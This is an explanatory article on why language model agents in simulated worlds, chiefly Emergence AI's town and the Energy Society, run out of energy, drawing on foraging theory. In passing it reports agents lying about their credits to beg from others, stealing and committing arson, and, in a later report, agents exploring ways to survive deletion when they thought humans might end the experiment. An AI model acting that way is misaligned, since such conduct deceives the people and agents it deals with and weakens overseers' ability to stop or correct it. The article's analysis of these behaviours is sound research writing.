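# Why some language model agents neglect survival goals in long-running environments

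## What it means for an agent to neglect its survival

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. A language model agent is such a model run in a loop. It reads a description of its situation, chooses an action, and reads the result before choosing again. Researchers place these agents in simulated worlds, often long-horizon environments, where results depend on hundreds or thousands of linked actions over days or many rounds. In many of these worlds, an agent has an energy level, and the simulation removes the agent when that level reaches zero.

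Some agents have the means to restore their energy and still let it run out. In 2026, the company Emergence AI ran a simulated town in which all ten agents built on OpenAI's model GPT-5-mini died within seven days. Emergence AI's *Emergence World* reports that they died because they "failed to take actions related to survival". The magazine Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents "forgot to prioritize their own survival", which is a claim about why they failed to act. The number of deaths cannot establish that claim, because an agent can run out of energy for several reasons, most of which have nothing to do with neglect.

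### The loop, the scaffold and the context window

The model does only part of an agent's work. The scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, builds each prompt (the text the model reads before it answers), stores memories and carries out actions.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, print one complete turn of such a loop. The simulated world is a 30-by-30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple programmed agents compete for resources. The scaffold first sends the model a fixed text of rules: moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and stepping onto an energy source adds 50. It then describes the agent's current situation. In the printed example, the agent holds 343 units, has survived 20 steps and has ten energy sources in view, each listed by its coordinates. The model replies with a summary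 of the situation, its "thoughts", one action (here, to stay), an optional message to its neighbours and a note for its own memory. The scaffold carries out the action, saves the note and writes the next prompt, which includes the agent's notes from only the last three steps.

The model keeps nothing between calls and its parameters stay fixed during the run, so an earlier event can affect the next action only if the scaffold puts some trace of it back into the prompt. Some scaffolds use *Sugarscape*-style notes. *TerraLingua* (2026), another grid world, passes a single short note from each step to the next. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a record of its last ten rounds. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the most elaborate arrangement, used in Emergence AI's town. At the start of every turn, the scaffold assembles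 a long prompt from a database. The prompt contains the agent's role, relationships, stored memories, summaries of past experiences and conversations, current needs, money and several pages of guidance.

Scaffolds use summaries partly because space is limited. Every model has a context window, the text it can read at one time when it chooses its next action. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* points out that the model's own output has to fit in the window too. An agent's history grows with every action, so over a long run the scaffold must shorten it or leave parts out. The agent's energy level is a number in a line of the prompt, subject to the same limits as the rest of the text, and the agent has no equivalent of hunger. In Emergence AI's town, that line comes after the role, the relationships and the memories.

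An agent's actions also depend on the scaffold. A model can request to recharge, but the request has no effect until the software executes it. In Emergence AI's town, the software blocks any action whose preconditions aren't met, and agents can recharge only at home.

### How a simulation creates a survival need

A survival need is a quantity that falls over time, that the agent can restore by acting, and that ends the agent's run if it reaches zero. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), a simulation of moral evolution, this quantity is health, which has a maximum of 40 points. A plant restores 3 points, a killed prey animal restores 13, and an agent with none left dies.

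The details decide how hard the need is to meet. Hansen and colleagues charge their agents for writing. Each call to the model costs

C = k × T × S^α

where C is the energy spent, T the number of tokens the model generates (its reasoning included), S the size of the model in billions of parameters, and k and α are constants, normally 0.015 and 0.5. A reply of 2,000 tokens therefore costs a model of size 4 some 60 units and a model of size 9 some 90. Agents earn energy by answering exam questions, at 200, 500 or 800 units for a correct answer depending on difficulty. Deliberating about how to stay active uses up the very energy that keeps the agent active.

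In Emergence AI's town, restoring energy takes more steps. Energy falls constantly, and recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more only by presenting its achievements to the other agents and winning their votes. An agent could monitor its energy closely and still run out because it lacks the credits to recharge.

An agent "dies" in these worlds when its run ends and the scaffold stops calling the model on its behalf. The model itself is unaffected and continues to serve the other agents built on it. Hansen and colleagues state that they use "survival" only as an analogy, and in their world an agent that has shut down at zero energy becomes active again if another agent donates energy to it. "Neglect" likewise refers only to a pattern of actions, not to what, if anything, an agent feels.

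### Three ways survival enters a prompt

The code fixes what happens at zero. The prompt determines whether the agent has any instruction that bears on avoiding it.

Survival can be a stated goal. For example, Hansen and colleagues prompt their agents to treat staying active as their primary motivation and maximizing energy as an objective. An agent that lets its energy run out under such a prompt has failed at something it was asked to do.

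Survival can also be a means to another goal. One role in Emergence AI's town is an explorer, whose guiding aim is to map the world and publish the findings. An agent that has run out of energy can't map anything, so this aim gives it a reason to recharge, but the model has to make that connection itself. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would tend to make this connection.

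Survival can also appear only as a fact about the environment. Masumori and Ikegami included a rule that agents whose energy drops below zero "die and are removed from the world", but they did not instruct the agents to prevent this, because they wanted any survival behaviour to come from the model and not from an order. An agent that stood still until it died would not have disobeyed any instruction. Its death would be evidence about the model's default tendencies, whereas a death in the Energy Society is evidence about how well the model follows a goal.

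Real prompts mix the three. Akkil and colleagues print one that includes the fact ("YOU WILL DIE if it reaches 0%"), a role with an aim that requires staying alive, and, near the end, an "ultimate goal" to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment". Living is therefore an explicit goal for every agent in the town, but the prompt lists it with five others and does not rank them.

### Neglect and four things that look like it

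An agent neglects its survival when it fails to restore a survival need even though it has the information, means and time to do so. It has the information if its context window contains its energy level and the rule about what happens when energy reaches zero. It has the means if an action that restores energy is available and it has the resources the action requires. It has the time if enough turns remain to complete the action. If the agent lacked any of these, or caused its own death on purpose, the death needs a different explanation.

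In some environments, no agent can survive. In one of their tests, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. An agent could delay its death by killing the other, but could not prevent it. Less extreme cases are harder to classify. In the competitive version of the Energy Society, the two largest models shut down in all five runs, having earned only 0.55 and 0.38 units of energy for each unit they spent. When Hansen and colleagues removed the extra energy charge for larger models, no agent shut down, so the charge was evidently the main cause of the shutdowns. This does not prove that the large models were bound to shut down, because they might have lasted longer by writing less or choosing easier questions.

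On a graph of energy over time, an agent that tries and fails to earn energy looks the same as one that neglects it. Wrong answers in the Energy Society use up energy and earn none. When Hansen and colleagues removed the agents' memory of past rounds, one small model that had previously survived every competitive run shut down in one run of five, after repeated failures. It was working for energy throughout, and poor judgement about which questions to try is a different fault from neglecting a need.

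An agent may also give up its survival deliberately. When instructed to maximize the energy of the whole group, the same small model used 29% of its actions for donations and shut down in two of five runs. Hansen and colleagues describe this as self-sacrifice. The term fits best when there is evidence that the agent considered its own energy, since an agent that never checked how much it had left may have miscalculated. Emergence AI reports a clearer case, in which an agent cast the deciding vote for its own removal from the town and explained why in its diary.

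The last possibility is a fault in the software. Hansen and colleagues counted about three errors per run across five agents. In each, the model produced an invalid action or broke the required format, and the scaffold used a default instead. These errors are too few to explain their main results, but one lost turn can be fatal to an agent close to zero. In Emergence AI's town, the scaffold retries three times when a call to a model fails. A longer outage could make an agent miss several turns while its energy kept falling.

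### Reading a log

This invented example shows how to use evidence to tell these cases apart. An agent is assigned to survey a town and loses 5 units of energy per turn. At home, it can spend one credit and one turn to restore its energy to 100. Walking home from anywhere in town takes one turn. Every prompt is supposed to contain the agent's current energy level and the rule that the run ends when energy reaches zero. The log below shows selected turns.

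| Turn | Energy | Credits | Place | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3 | Home | Walk to the library | Done |
| 6 | 70 | 3 | Library | Write up survey notes | Done |
| 12 | 40 | 3 | Library | Store a memory: "Energy 40, recharge later" | Done |
| 16 | 20 | 3 | Square | Interview a resident | Done |
| 18 | 10 | 3 | Square | Publish the survey | Done |
| 19 | 5 | 3 | Square | Plan the next survey | Done |
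| 20 | 0 | 3 | Square | None | Agent removed |

As it stands, this case is survival neglect. The memory stored at turn 12 shows that the model had received the energy level, and the agent had enough credits to pay. At turn 18, it published the survey instead of setting off for home. That was its last chance to leave, because it would have arrived at turn 19 with 5 units of energy left.

Small differences in the log would change that verdict. If the agent had started with 0 credits and there had been no way to earn any before turn 20, no agent could have survived. Even three credits could keep the agent alive only until turn 80, so in a longer run the analyst also has to ask whether any agent could have earned a fourth. If the agent had set off at turn 18 but taken a wrong turning, the log would show a failed attempt to survive. If it had paid all three credits to a resident with less energy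 at turn 16, that would suggest sacrifice, especially if it had also written a note accepting the consequence. The payment would be better evidence than the note, because a model generates its stated reasons like any other text, and they may not match what produced the action.

A software fault might appear in the last column as a recharge request at turn 19 followed by an error, or it might not appear in this table at all. If the scaffold had stopped updating the prompt after turn 12, the prompt would have kept showing "40" until the end, while the table, which is drawn from the simulation's database, showed the true decline. To rule this out, an analyst needs the exact prompts the model received as well as the list of actions.

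Published excerpts seldom include all of this information. Akkil and colleagues report that one agent in the town run on Grok 4.1 Fast kept saying that its energy was at 0% and that it was dying, and begged others for a single credit, while the simulation's records showed it had about 15. It never recharged. They classify the episode as deception about money, and rule out an outdated prompt as the explanation because the claim persisted for too long. The credits show that the agent had the means to recharge. But without knowing its true energy level, its location and how many turns it had left, we can't tell whether it neglected its survival or lied about its energy as well as its credits.

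A complete log can show that an agent neglected its survival without showing why. Finding the reason means answering four questions in order. The first is whether the agent could earn enough to buy the energy it needed. If it could not, it did not neglect its survival. The second is whether the agent regulates its needs at all, meaning that it becomes more likely to restore a level as that level falls. If it does so when the prompt contains little else, the third question is whether other text in the longer prompt, such as the role, the conversations or the task at hand, distracted it. The fourth is which experiment would distinguish an agent that never regulates its energy from one that was distracted from doing so, since both can leave identical logs.

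## A case in full: the simulated town in which every GPT-5-mini agent died

The ten GPT-5-mini agents died in a study that Emergence AI published in May 2026. Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of a simulated town, Emergence World, for 15 days each. Every copy had ten agents, the same rules and the same starting conditions, and only the language model behind the agents differed. All ten agents survived in two of the towns and all ten died in two others, so survival was possible with at least some models. The study was not designed to explain the deaths.

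### Five copies of one town

The town has more than 40 locations, including a town hall, a library, a police station and the agents' homes. Its clock and weather match New York's, and the agents can read real news and search the internet. They do everything through tools, which are commands that the scaffold carries out, such as walking somewhere, sending a message or writing a blog post. About 30 of the more than 120 tools are always available. Many of the others become available only in particular places or situations, so part of an agent's task is to discover what it can do.

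Four of the towns each ran on a single model: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini. In the fifth, three agents ran on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. Every town had ten characters with the same names and professions, so five separate agents are called Mira. All five are behaviour analysts, but they behaved very differently.

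### How an agent stays alive

Energy runs from 0 to 100 and, according to the prompt, falls faster when an agent spends its time on "empty talk and just passive observation". Recharging at home costs credits, and each agent starts with three.

To earn a fourth, an agent has to turn up at the right time to pitch for a grant at a landmark called Victory Arch, where the agents vote every few days. The town's constitution requires each pitch to include something the others can verify, such as a blog post, a record of code the agent has run or a change to a building. The agent must then win votes from agents who need credits too, and who can choose "none" if they decide nobody has done anything substantial. An agent can also ask for a gift, or steal up to ten credits from another agent, which is a crime in the town.

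Agents die only if they run out of energy or the other agents vote to remove them. A punch can't kill an agent by itself, so the violence that press reports emphasize in the Grok town could contribute to deaths only indirectly. Theft takes credits that an agent needs, and arson closes a building for four hours, presumably even a home where an agent recharges.

How hard it is to stay alive depends on how fast energy falls, what a recharge costs, how often grants are available, and whether an agent dies as soon as its energy reaches zero. The paper includes none of these details. In the printed prompt, the length of the grant cycle is an unfilled placeholder, and the tool catalogue describes recharging only as restoring energy. The project's public repository lists a separate document on the credit economy.

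One secondhand account, an AI consultancy's blog post titled *What No Benchmark Can Measure*, does give a grace period, with agents dying only after their energy has been depleted for more than 48 hours. But the post says agents can recharge in cafés as well as at home, while the paper's tool catalogue restricts recharging to the home. It also places the first signs of trouble "weeks before population reached zero", although both towns that died out did so within about a week. The grace period therefore needs confirmation from a better source.

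When agents in several towns begged for help, they typically asked for one credit, which suggests that they believed one was enough for a recharge. If they were right, three credits would have bought three recharges. Whether three recharges could cover 15 days depends on the missing decay rate.

### What else the prompt contains

Every prompt includes the agent's energy level, a warning of death at 0%, and a label for how urgent the need is. The scaffold adds an emergency message when a need becomes critically low. If the scaffold worked as described, the GPT-5-mini agents should therefore have received repeated warnings.

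The instructions for acting on those warnings are less clear. The prompt gives directions for restoring three other needs, which are knowledge, self-care and influence. For example, an agent restores its self-care by going home and using a particular tool. The line about energy contains no such directions. A later block about currency says that recharging costs credits, but the printed prompt never mentions that an agent has to be at home to do it. An agent might learn this from the description of the recharging tool, or from the emergency message, whose wording the paper does not include. But if the scaffold shows the recharging tool only to agents who are already at home, an agent that stayed out would have to find it by chance.

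This affects whether the deaths count as neglect, since an agent that doesn't know how to recharge lacks information it needs. The Claude and Gemini agents evidently worked out how to recharge from the same prompt, so the information probably wasn't missing entirely. But a weaker model could still have failed to work it out, even if it treated its energy level as important.

The rest of the prompt gives the agent other things to do. Each role has a "north star", an aim to pursue throughout the run. Mira is supposed to model the other agents accurately enough to engineer their behaviour. Flora, the resource strategist, is supposed to create an economy in which doing nothing is expensive. None of the ten role descriptions mentions energy. Kade, the risk researcher, is even encouraged to "wager your resources on uncertain outcomes", although agents use those resources to restore their energy.

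After describing the roles, needs and currency, the prompt lists civic duties, which include reading the public noticeboard, judging proposals at the town hall and exploring the city, but not recharging. It calls scientific exploration "the richest calling in Emergence World". A later block, headed "BIAS TOWARD ACTION", urges agents to make progress towards their north stars.

Two technical instructions could also affect survival. Agents must communicate only through tools, and the scaffold discards whatever they write in their final reply. If a model only wrote there that it was going home to recharge, it would not have moved. Agents also end their own turns by calling a tool that records their mood, so a model that calls it early gets less done.

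In a post announcing the project, Akkil lists work under "large context window stress" among the things the town tests. The paper does not include prompt lengths, so readers cannot tell from it whether the GPT-5-mini agents' prompts were very short or very long when they died.

### What happened in each town

The table gives the main results. It counts only buildings visited, and tools used, by at least three of the ten agents. The tool figures exclude criminal tools. Most of the numbers come from Akkil and colleagues. In *Five Worlds, Five Fates*, Tyl (2026) compiled the vote totals for the Gemini, Grok and mixed towns from the company's graphs.

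| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Buildings visited | Tools used | Public posts | Town-hall votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 88.2% | 72.6% | 249 | 332 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 94.1% | 76.9% | 281 | 161 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | 64.7% | 56.4% | 18 | 35 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 23.5% | 21.4% | 12 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 100% | 82.1% | 360 | 178 |

Survival did not depend on good behaviour. The Gemini agents committed more crimes than any others and all lived, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed almost none and all died. The two towns where everyone survived had working economies. Agents gave each other an average of 0.81 credits per agent per day in the Claude town and 1.40 in the Gemini town. The Claude agents also passed twelve measures on their first day, including a tax on inactive agents and a market for exchanging credits. But sharing alone was not enough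 to keep agents alive. Agents in the mixed town gave each other by far the most, 4.44 credits per agent per day, and seven of the ten died.

Only three agents survived in the mixed town, and two of them were the Claude agents, Kade and Lovely. At least one of the two GPT-5-mini agents and at least two of the three Gemini agents must therefore have died there, although every agent in the all-Gemini town lived. Survival evidently depended on an agent's neighbours as well as its model.

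The Grok and GPT-5-mini towns may also have ended closer together than the reported four and seven days suggest. The paper's daily counts still show new suspected violations by Grok agents on the sixth calendar date of the run, and by GPT-5-mini agents on the seventh. If the two towns ended at nearly the same time, the cause could be the same. The agents in both might have spent their three credits and failed to earn more, or might never have recharged.

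### The GPT-5-mini town

The GPT-5-mini agents did little. They made two proposals at the town hall, and nobody voted on either. They published 12 posts. Only about 25 of the 117 tools were used by three or more agents. Agents can formally declare a relationship with another agent, such as friend or rival. The GPT-5-mini agents made one of the 90 possible declarations.

The Grok agents died at least as soon but explored nearly three times as many buildings and used more than twice as many tools, so early death doesn't explain why the GPT-5-mini agents explored so little and used so few tools.

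A rough calculation suggests that the GPT-5-mini agents did little. Akkil and colleagues report that violations made up 0.4% of actions in the GPT-5-mini town. If that rate is based on the two recorded crimes, the ten agents took about 500 actions in a week, or about seven each per day. Kade, an agent in the Claude town, took 1,826 actions over its run, or about 120 per day. The estimate could be well off, because the study's crime counts do not always match (it gives both 352 and 237 for the mixed town), but even a fivefold error would leave the GPT-5-mini agents far less active than Kade.

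If this is right, we need to explain why the agents did so little at all, rather than why they put their roles ahead of recharging, because an agent that takes seven actions a day is hardly pursuing its role. It may have ended its turns too early, written its intentions in replies that the scaffold discarded, or received fewer turns than agents in the other towns. The last two would be problems with how the model and the scaffold worked together, so they would be little evidence of how the model weighs survival.

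Judging by the violation rates in the mixed town, the explorer Horizon, which ran on GPT-5-mini, took only about 200 actions, compared with 4,122 for Kade. Spark, the other GPT-5-mini agent, took several times as many as Horizon, so the same model could evidently be more active in other circumstances, although some of the difference may come from how long each agent lived.

The missing votes might also have contributed to the deaths. The published total covers proposals at the town hall, not grants at Victory Arch, so the agents may have voted on grants. If they didn't, no agent could have earned credits, and each would have had only its first three plus any it could beg or steal, however carefully it watched its energy. That would not explain the death of an agent that hadn't spent its starting credits. The paper doesn't report how many credits the GPT-5-mini agents had when they died, and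 none of the study's eleven indicators counts recharges.

### Agents that announced they were dying

The Grok town's Mira begged for a credit while holding about 15, five times her starting balance.

Akkil and colleagues found her by checking suspected lies against the town's records of every credit transfer. Other agents also falsely claimed to have no credits, warned that they would shut down, and asked several neighbours for one credit each. The researchers confirmed 18 such claims in the Claude town, seven in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. These counts are higher than the number of times agents decided to lie, because one plea sent to five neighbours counts as five claims. The model that screened the logs flagged no deception in the GPT-5-mini town.

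The Claude agents made the most false pleas and all survived. For an agent that does recharge, exaggerating its poverty could be a way to build up a reserve. Mira made the same kind of plea but left her reserve unused. Talk about dying is therefore poor evidence of whether an agent is managing its energy, and has to be checked against the agent's actions.

### Explanations that go beyond the data

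Journalists and bloggers offered explanations for the deaths that the study did not. Angelo (2026), in the Fortune article quoted earlier, writes that the GPT-5-mini agents forgot to put survival first. Tyl writes that they "talked themselves to death", spending the week in meetings about cooperation. Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* concludes from the two proposals that the agents "did not bother doing anything". *What No Benchmark Can Measure* attributes the deaths to a gradual loss of consistency over a long run.

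These accounts can't all be right. To forget about its energy, an agent must first have noticed it, which an agent that does nothing may never have done. Gizmodo's description fits the published figures best, but it doesn't explain what happened. Tyl's account fits them worst, because the counts of posts, votes and relationships were all close to zero. The published figures don't include totals for private conversations, though, so long meetings can't be ruled out.

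Tyl also places the agent that voted for its own removal, a different Mira, in the Gemini town, but no agent died there in the reported run. The vote more likely happened in the mixed town, where Mira also ran on Gemini and seven agents died. If so, at least one of those seven deaths was a removal unrelated to energy.

Akkil and colleagues are more careful in their announcement, where they write that they do not present their observations as causal claims about the models. The paper comes closest to giving a cause in its definition of the survival indicator, under which low survival suggests poor resource management, poor cooperation "or both". Even so, the company has a commercial interest in how people read the results because, as Gizmodo points out, it sells the formally verified safety architectures that it recommends as the remedy.

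### How far the results can be trusted

The company ran each configuration several times and reports that the overall outcome was consistent, but it published figures for only one representative run per town. It doesn't say how many runs there were or how many agents survived in the others. The ten deaths in the GPT-5-mini town are also not independent results, because the agents shared one economy and depended on each other for grants, so a single collective failure could have killed all of them.

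Most of the models were their companies' cheaper versions, chosen because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive. The Grok model was a version without reasoning, so it did not work through a problem at length before answering. The results therefore can't show how each company's best model would have done, and by late 2026 all of these models were well behind the leading ones.

Akkil and colleagues did not vary the prompt, which is the most important limit on explaining the deaths. They never removed the roles, shortened the memories or added directions for recharging to see whether more agents lived. The Claude and Gemini agents received the same text, so the text alone can't have caused the deaths. It might still have been too much for GPT-5-mini, but only an experiment that changes the text for that model could establish this.

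The paper classifies the GPT-5-mini town as "dysfunction without governance", a category whose definition begins "Population is intact", even though every agent died. The town meets the numerical threshold for another category, "collapse", which applies when fewer than half of the agents are still operating before the 15 days are over. The paper also describes the GPT-5-mini agents as ceasing activity partway through, while it describes the Grok population as collapsing. This may only be loose wording, but it leaves unclear whether the GPT-5-mini agents kept acting until their energy ran out or stopped first and died later, and those two sequences would need different explanations.

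An analyst could settle much of this from the logs, because the software records every tool call and its response to a recharge includes the agent's credit balance. They could list when each GPT-5-mini agent recharged, whether it tried and failed, and how many credits it had left at the end. The paper announces the release of logs for the representative runs, but the repository's front page, which links to a replay of each town, still describes the full tool-call data as "coming soon". The published commentary relies on the company's summaries and graphs, and Tyl notes that the complete data had not yet appeared.

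### The second season

The repository lists a second season with newer and stronger models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a reasoning version of Grok 4.2 and GPT-5.4) and another mixed town. The season was under way by July 2026, according to JDN's interview with the company's chief executive, *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026). If GPT-5.4 agents also died under the same rules, the limits of a small model would probably not be the only cause.

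Later results concern a different kind of threat. *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, relays a Bloomberg report on seven towns that ran for 16 days. The researchers staged phishing attacks and spread false information in the towns. In one scenario, agents voted to "kill" another agent based on claims they had not checked. When agents thought that humans might end the experiment, they explored ways to survive deletion. The report doesn't give the number of agents that ran out of energy, so it can't show whether the newer models had become better at recharging.

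## Checking whether survival was affordable: foraging theory and energy budgets

An agent can stay alive indefinitely only if it earns energy at least as fast as it spends it. The log records how much the agent earned, but to judge whether it neglected its survival, an analyst also needs to know the most it could have earned. Ecologists who study optimal foraging theory have calculated such maximums for animals since the 1960s. They work out how an animal would feed if it made the best use of its time, then compare this with how real animals feed.

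### How much a forager can earn

Pianka (1988), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalls that foraging theory "literally did not exist in 1965". In 1966, he and his fellow ecologist Robert MacArthur published a model of which foods an animal should accept. Every item takes time to find and more time to catch and eat. When food is scarce, the animal should eat almost anything it meets, because finding something better would take too long. It can pass over a poor item when food is plentiful, because it will probably find a better one in the time it would have spent catching and eating the poor one.

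In 1976, Eric Charnov worked out how long an animal should stay in one place as the food there runs down. His marginal value theorem applies when food comes in separate patches, such as berry bushes, and the animal gets no food while travelling between them. Dunning quotes Charnov's rule in *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*, which is that the animal should leave when its intake rate falls to the "average capture rate for the habitat".

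The derivation is short if all patches are alike. Let g(t) be the energy a forager gains by spending time t in a patch, and T the time it takes to travel to the next one. A full cycle of travelling and feeding takes T + t, so the forager's long-run rate of gain is

r(t) = g(t) / (T + t)

At the best leaving time, the derivative of this rate is zero:

[g′(t) × (T + t) − g(t)] / (T + t)² = 0

This simplifies to

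g′(t) = g(t) / (T + t)

The left side is the patch's yield rate when the forager leaves. The right side is the forager's average rate over the whole cycle, including travel. As long as the patch yields more than the average, the forager gains by staying. The result requires the gains from a patch to level off eventually, as they do when food runs out. Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues (2013), in *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes*, note that at the best leaving time both sides equal the highest long-run rate the habitat allows, which is the number an analyst needs.

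For example, suppose each patch holds 100 units of energy, and the forager collects them quickly at first and then more and more slowly:

g(t) = 100 × (1 − e^(−0.1t))

With a travel time of 10, the two sides of the equation are equal when t is about 11.5. The forager leaves with 68 units of energy after a cycle of 21.5, so it gains about 3.2 units per unit of time. With a travel time of 40, it should stay until about 19.4. It then leaves with 86 units but gains only about 1.4 per unit of time. If staying alive uses 2 units of energy per unit of time, the forager can survive in the first habitat, but in the second it eventually starves however well it forages. It starves in any habitat where the travel time is above about 24.

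The forager doesn't have to time its departures very well to survive in the first habitat. Any leaving time between about 3 and 39 earns at least 2 units of energy per unit of time, so a slightly inefficient leaving rule can't be the reason a forager starves there.

Long-run averages leave out the forager's reserves, though. In the second habitat, each cycle uses 119 units of energy and provides 86. A forager that set out with 200 units would complete four cycles and die on its fifth journey, after about 270 units of time. Its log would show it travelling and feeding until the end. If the researchers had stopped the run at 250, they would have counted it as a survivor. Whether a forager can survive therefore depends on its starting reserve and the length of the run, as well as on the energy it uses and gains in each cycle. Even in the first habitat, a forager needs at least 20 units in reserve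 to survive each journey.

### When a gamble is the best chance

In 1981, David Stephens modelled a small bird that has to store a certain amount of energy by nightfall to survive until morning. *Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) summarizes his conclusion, known as the energy-budget rule. Given two ways of feeding with the same average return, the bird should choose the steadier one if the average is enough to get it through the night. If the average isn't enough, the bird should choose the more variable one, because it may still get lucky and find enough food.

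If the bird's reserves at nightfall follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, its chance of surviving is

P = 1 − Φ((N − μ) / σ)

where N is the energy it needs, μ the average it can expect, σ the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the results vary), and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. Suppose the bird needs 10 units and both options average 9. With a standard deviation of 1, it survives about 16% of the time. With a standard deviation of 4, it survives about 40% of the time. If both options averaged 11, the steady option would be better, at 84% against 60%.

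Kacelnik and Bateson describe an experiment in which yellow-eyed juncos, which are small North American birds, chose between a feeder that always gave four seeds and another that gave one or seven with equal probability. At 19°C, they preferred the constant feeder. At 1°C, when staying warm used more energy, they preferred the variable one.

Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015) add in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity* that the choice matters much less when the average is far from what the bird needs. With an average of 20 in the example above, even the variable option succeeds more than 99% of the time, so ignoring the rule would barely reduce the bird's chance of success.

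The rule concerns what a forager can expect to have by the deadline, not what it has now. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, warn that low reserves do not always make gambling the best policy. An agent with 5 units left and a safe way to earn 20 should take the safe way. But if no safe option would keep it alive, a risky one may be its best chance of survival, and an analyst who sees only that its last action looked reckless would misjudge it.

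### Objections to optimality models

In the late 1970s, the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the assumption that natural selection explains every trait of an organism. UC Santa Cruz's *Optimal Foraging and Adaptational Hypotheses* calls this the most biting part of their challenge. It applied directly to foraging models, which assume that evolution has made animals efficient. Another critic, Russell Gray, wrote in 1987 that optimality models "weigh like a nightmare on the brain of the living".

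The models' exact predictions have often failed. In *Foraging Theory*, Stephens (1990) reports that he and John Krebs found only 11 clear quantitative fits in 125 studies, although about 64% of the studies were not designed to test quantitative predictions. The energy-budget rule also has a mixed record. Houston and Rosenström cite a review in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch between steady and variable options. They also note that animals often abandon a variable option after a bad result, which the rule never predicts.

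Stephens replies that the broader predictions have done much better. In almost every species tested, animals stay longer in a patch when the next one is further away. They also prefer food that yields more energy for the time spent handling it, a prediction that held in over 75% of the relevant studies by Gray's own count. Stephens no longer insists that animals maximize their long-run rate of gain, only that they tend to choose more food in less time. Lim and colleagues defend the energy-budget rule by arguing that many of its apparent failures involved animals in little danger of starving, so the wrong choice did them almost no harm.

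Most of this dispute is about whether evolution has made animals forage well. An analyst studying language model agents doesn't need any such assumption, because the calculation only shows what was possible. In *A Spatially Explicit Analogue of Charnov's Marginal Value Theorem*, Nolting, Hinkelman and Brassil similarly treat the theorem as a benchmark. If a real forager falls short of it, something else must be influencing its behaviour.

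As in foraging theory, the benchmark also depends on a correct list of options and constraints. An analyst who forgets that agents can ask for gifts may conclude that they couldn't have survived when they could. Assuming that every agent answers every question correctly has the opposite effect, and survival may look possible in a world where no real model could manage it. Prices and rewards are easier to determine in a simulation than in nature because they are in the code, but researchers have to publish them. The paper on Emergence AI's town leaves out the ones this calculation needs.

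### The Energy Society

Hansen and colleagues report how many units agents spend and earn in the Energy Society, which they released in July 2026. Larger models spend more units per token, and a correct answer to an exam question earns 200, 500 or 800 units.

A run lasts up to 30 rounds. In each round, the software offers 12 questions, four at each level of difficulty. Each agent first recommends an action to every agent, including itself. Each agent then privately chooses whether to attempt a question, donate energy or do nothing. Doing nothing uses a flat 10 units of energy. Agents that attempt a question see the possible answers only after making this choice, and if several answer the same question correctly, they split the reward. Everything they write uses energy, including the recommendations.

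Hansen and colleagues ran five small models whose weights anyone can download. They repeated each setting with the same five seeds, starting numbers that fix which questions the software draws. In the competitive version, they prompted agents to maximize their own energy. The table shows averages for that version, with and without the extra charge for larger models.

| Model | Size (billions of parameters) | Energy spent per round | Energy earned per unit spent | Rounds active | Spent per round, no size charge | Earned per unit spent, no size charge |
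|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 4 | 127 | 1.39 | 30 | 66 | 2.67 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 4 | 104 | 1.13 | 30 | 55 | 2.13 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 140 | 1.42 | 30 | 71 | 2.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 330 | 0.55 | 14.0 | 115 | 1.74 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 451 | 0.38 | 5.2 | 153 | 1.51 |

Removing the charge prevented every shutdown because it cut the price of tokens for every model, to half the original price for the smallest models and to a third for the largest.

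The larger models kept trying to earn energy. Qwen3-8B attempted a question in 90% of its actions and Qwen3.5-9B in 86%. They idled in the remaining actions, which may have been sensible, since an agent that usually loses energy by working lasts longer if it sometimes idles.

Their problem was how much they wrote. Dividing each model's spending by its price per token gives a rough estimate of its output. Qwen3.5-9B generated about 10,000 tokens per round whether each token cost 0.045 units or 0.015, and the other four models' output changed by less than 6%. By the logic of foraging theory, an agent should stop reasoning when another token would cost more than it adds to the expected reward, so it should write less when tokens are expensive. The prompt gave the price, but these averages show no sign that the agents adjusted to it. The comparison is rough because the larger models' figures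 with the charge come from fewer rounds. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the larger models may write so much because they were trained on long chains of reasoning.

Qwen3.5-9B could not have earned as many units as it spent by choosing different questions unless it also wrote at least a third less. It spent 451 units a round. A correct answer to a hard question earned 800 units, but in the competitive runs without the charge, the model answered only 34% of its hard questions and 56% of its medium ones correctly. At those rates, a hard question was worth about 270 units on average and a medium one about 280, before any splitting. An easy question was worth at most 200.

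Writing less might not have been enough for the agents to survive. When Hansen and colleagues removed the round of recommendations, Qwen3.5-9B's energy spending fell by half, to 223 units per round. The model lasted about 16 rounds on average but still shut down in four of five runs. Without recommendations, the agents chose fewer hard questions (20% of attempts, down from 38%). They also picked the same question as another agent more often, 21 times per run instead of about 13. At 223 units per round, an agent would still have lost energy after answering an easy question correctly. Yet across all the competitive variants, Qwen3.5-9B chose easy questions almost half the time.

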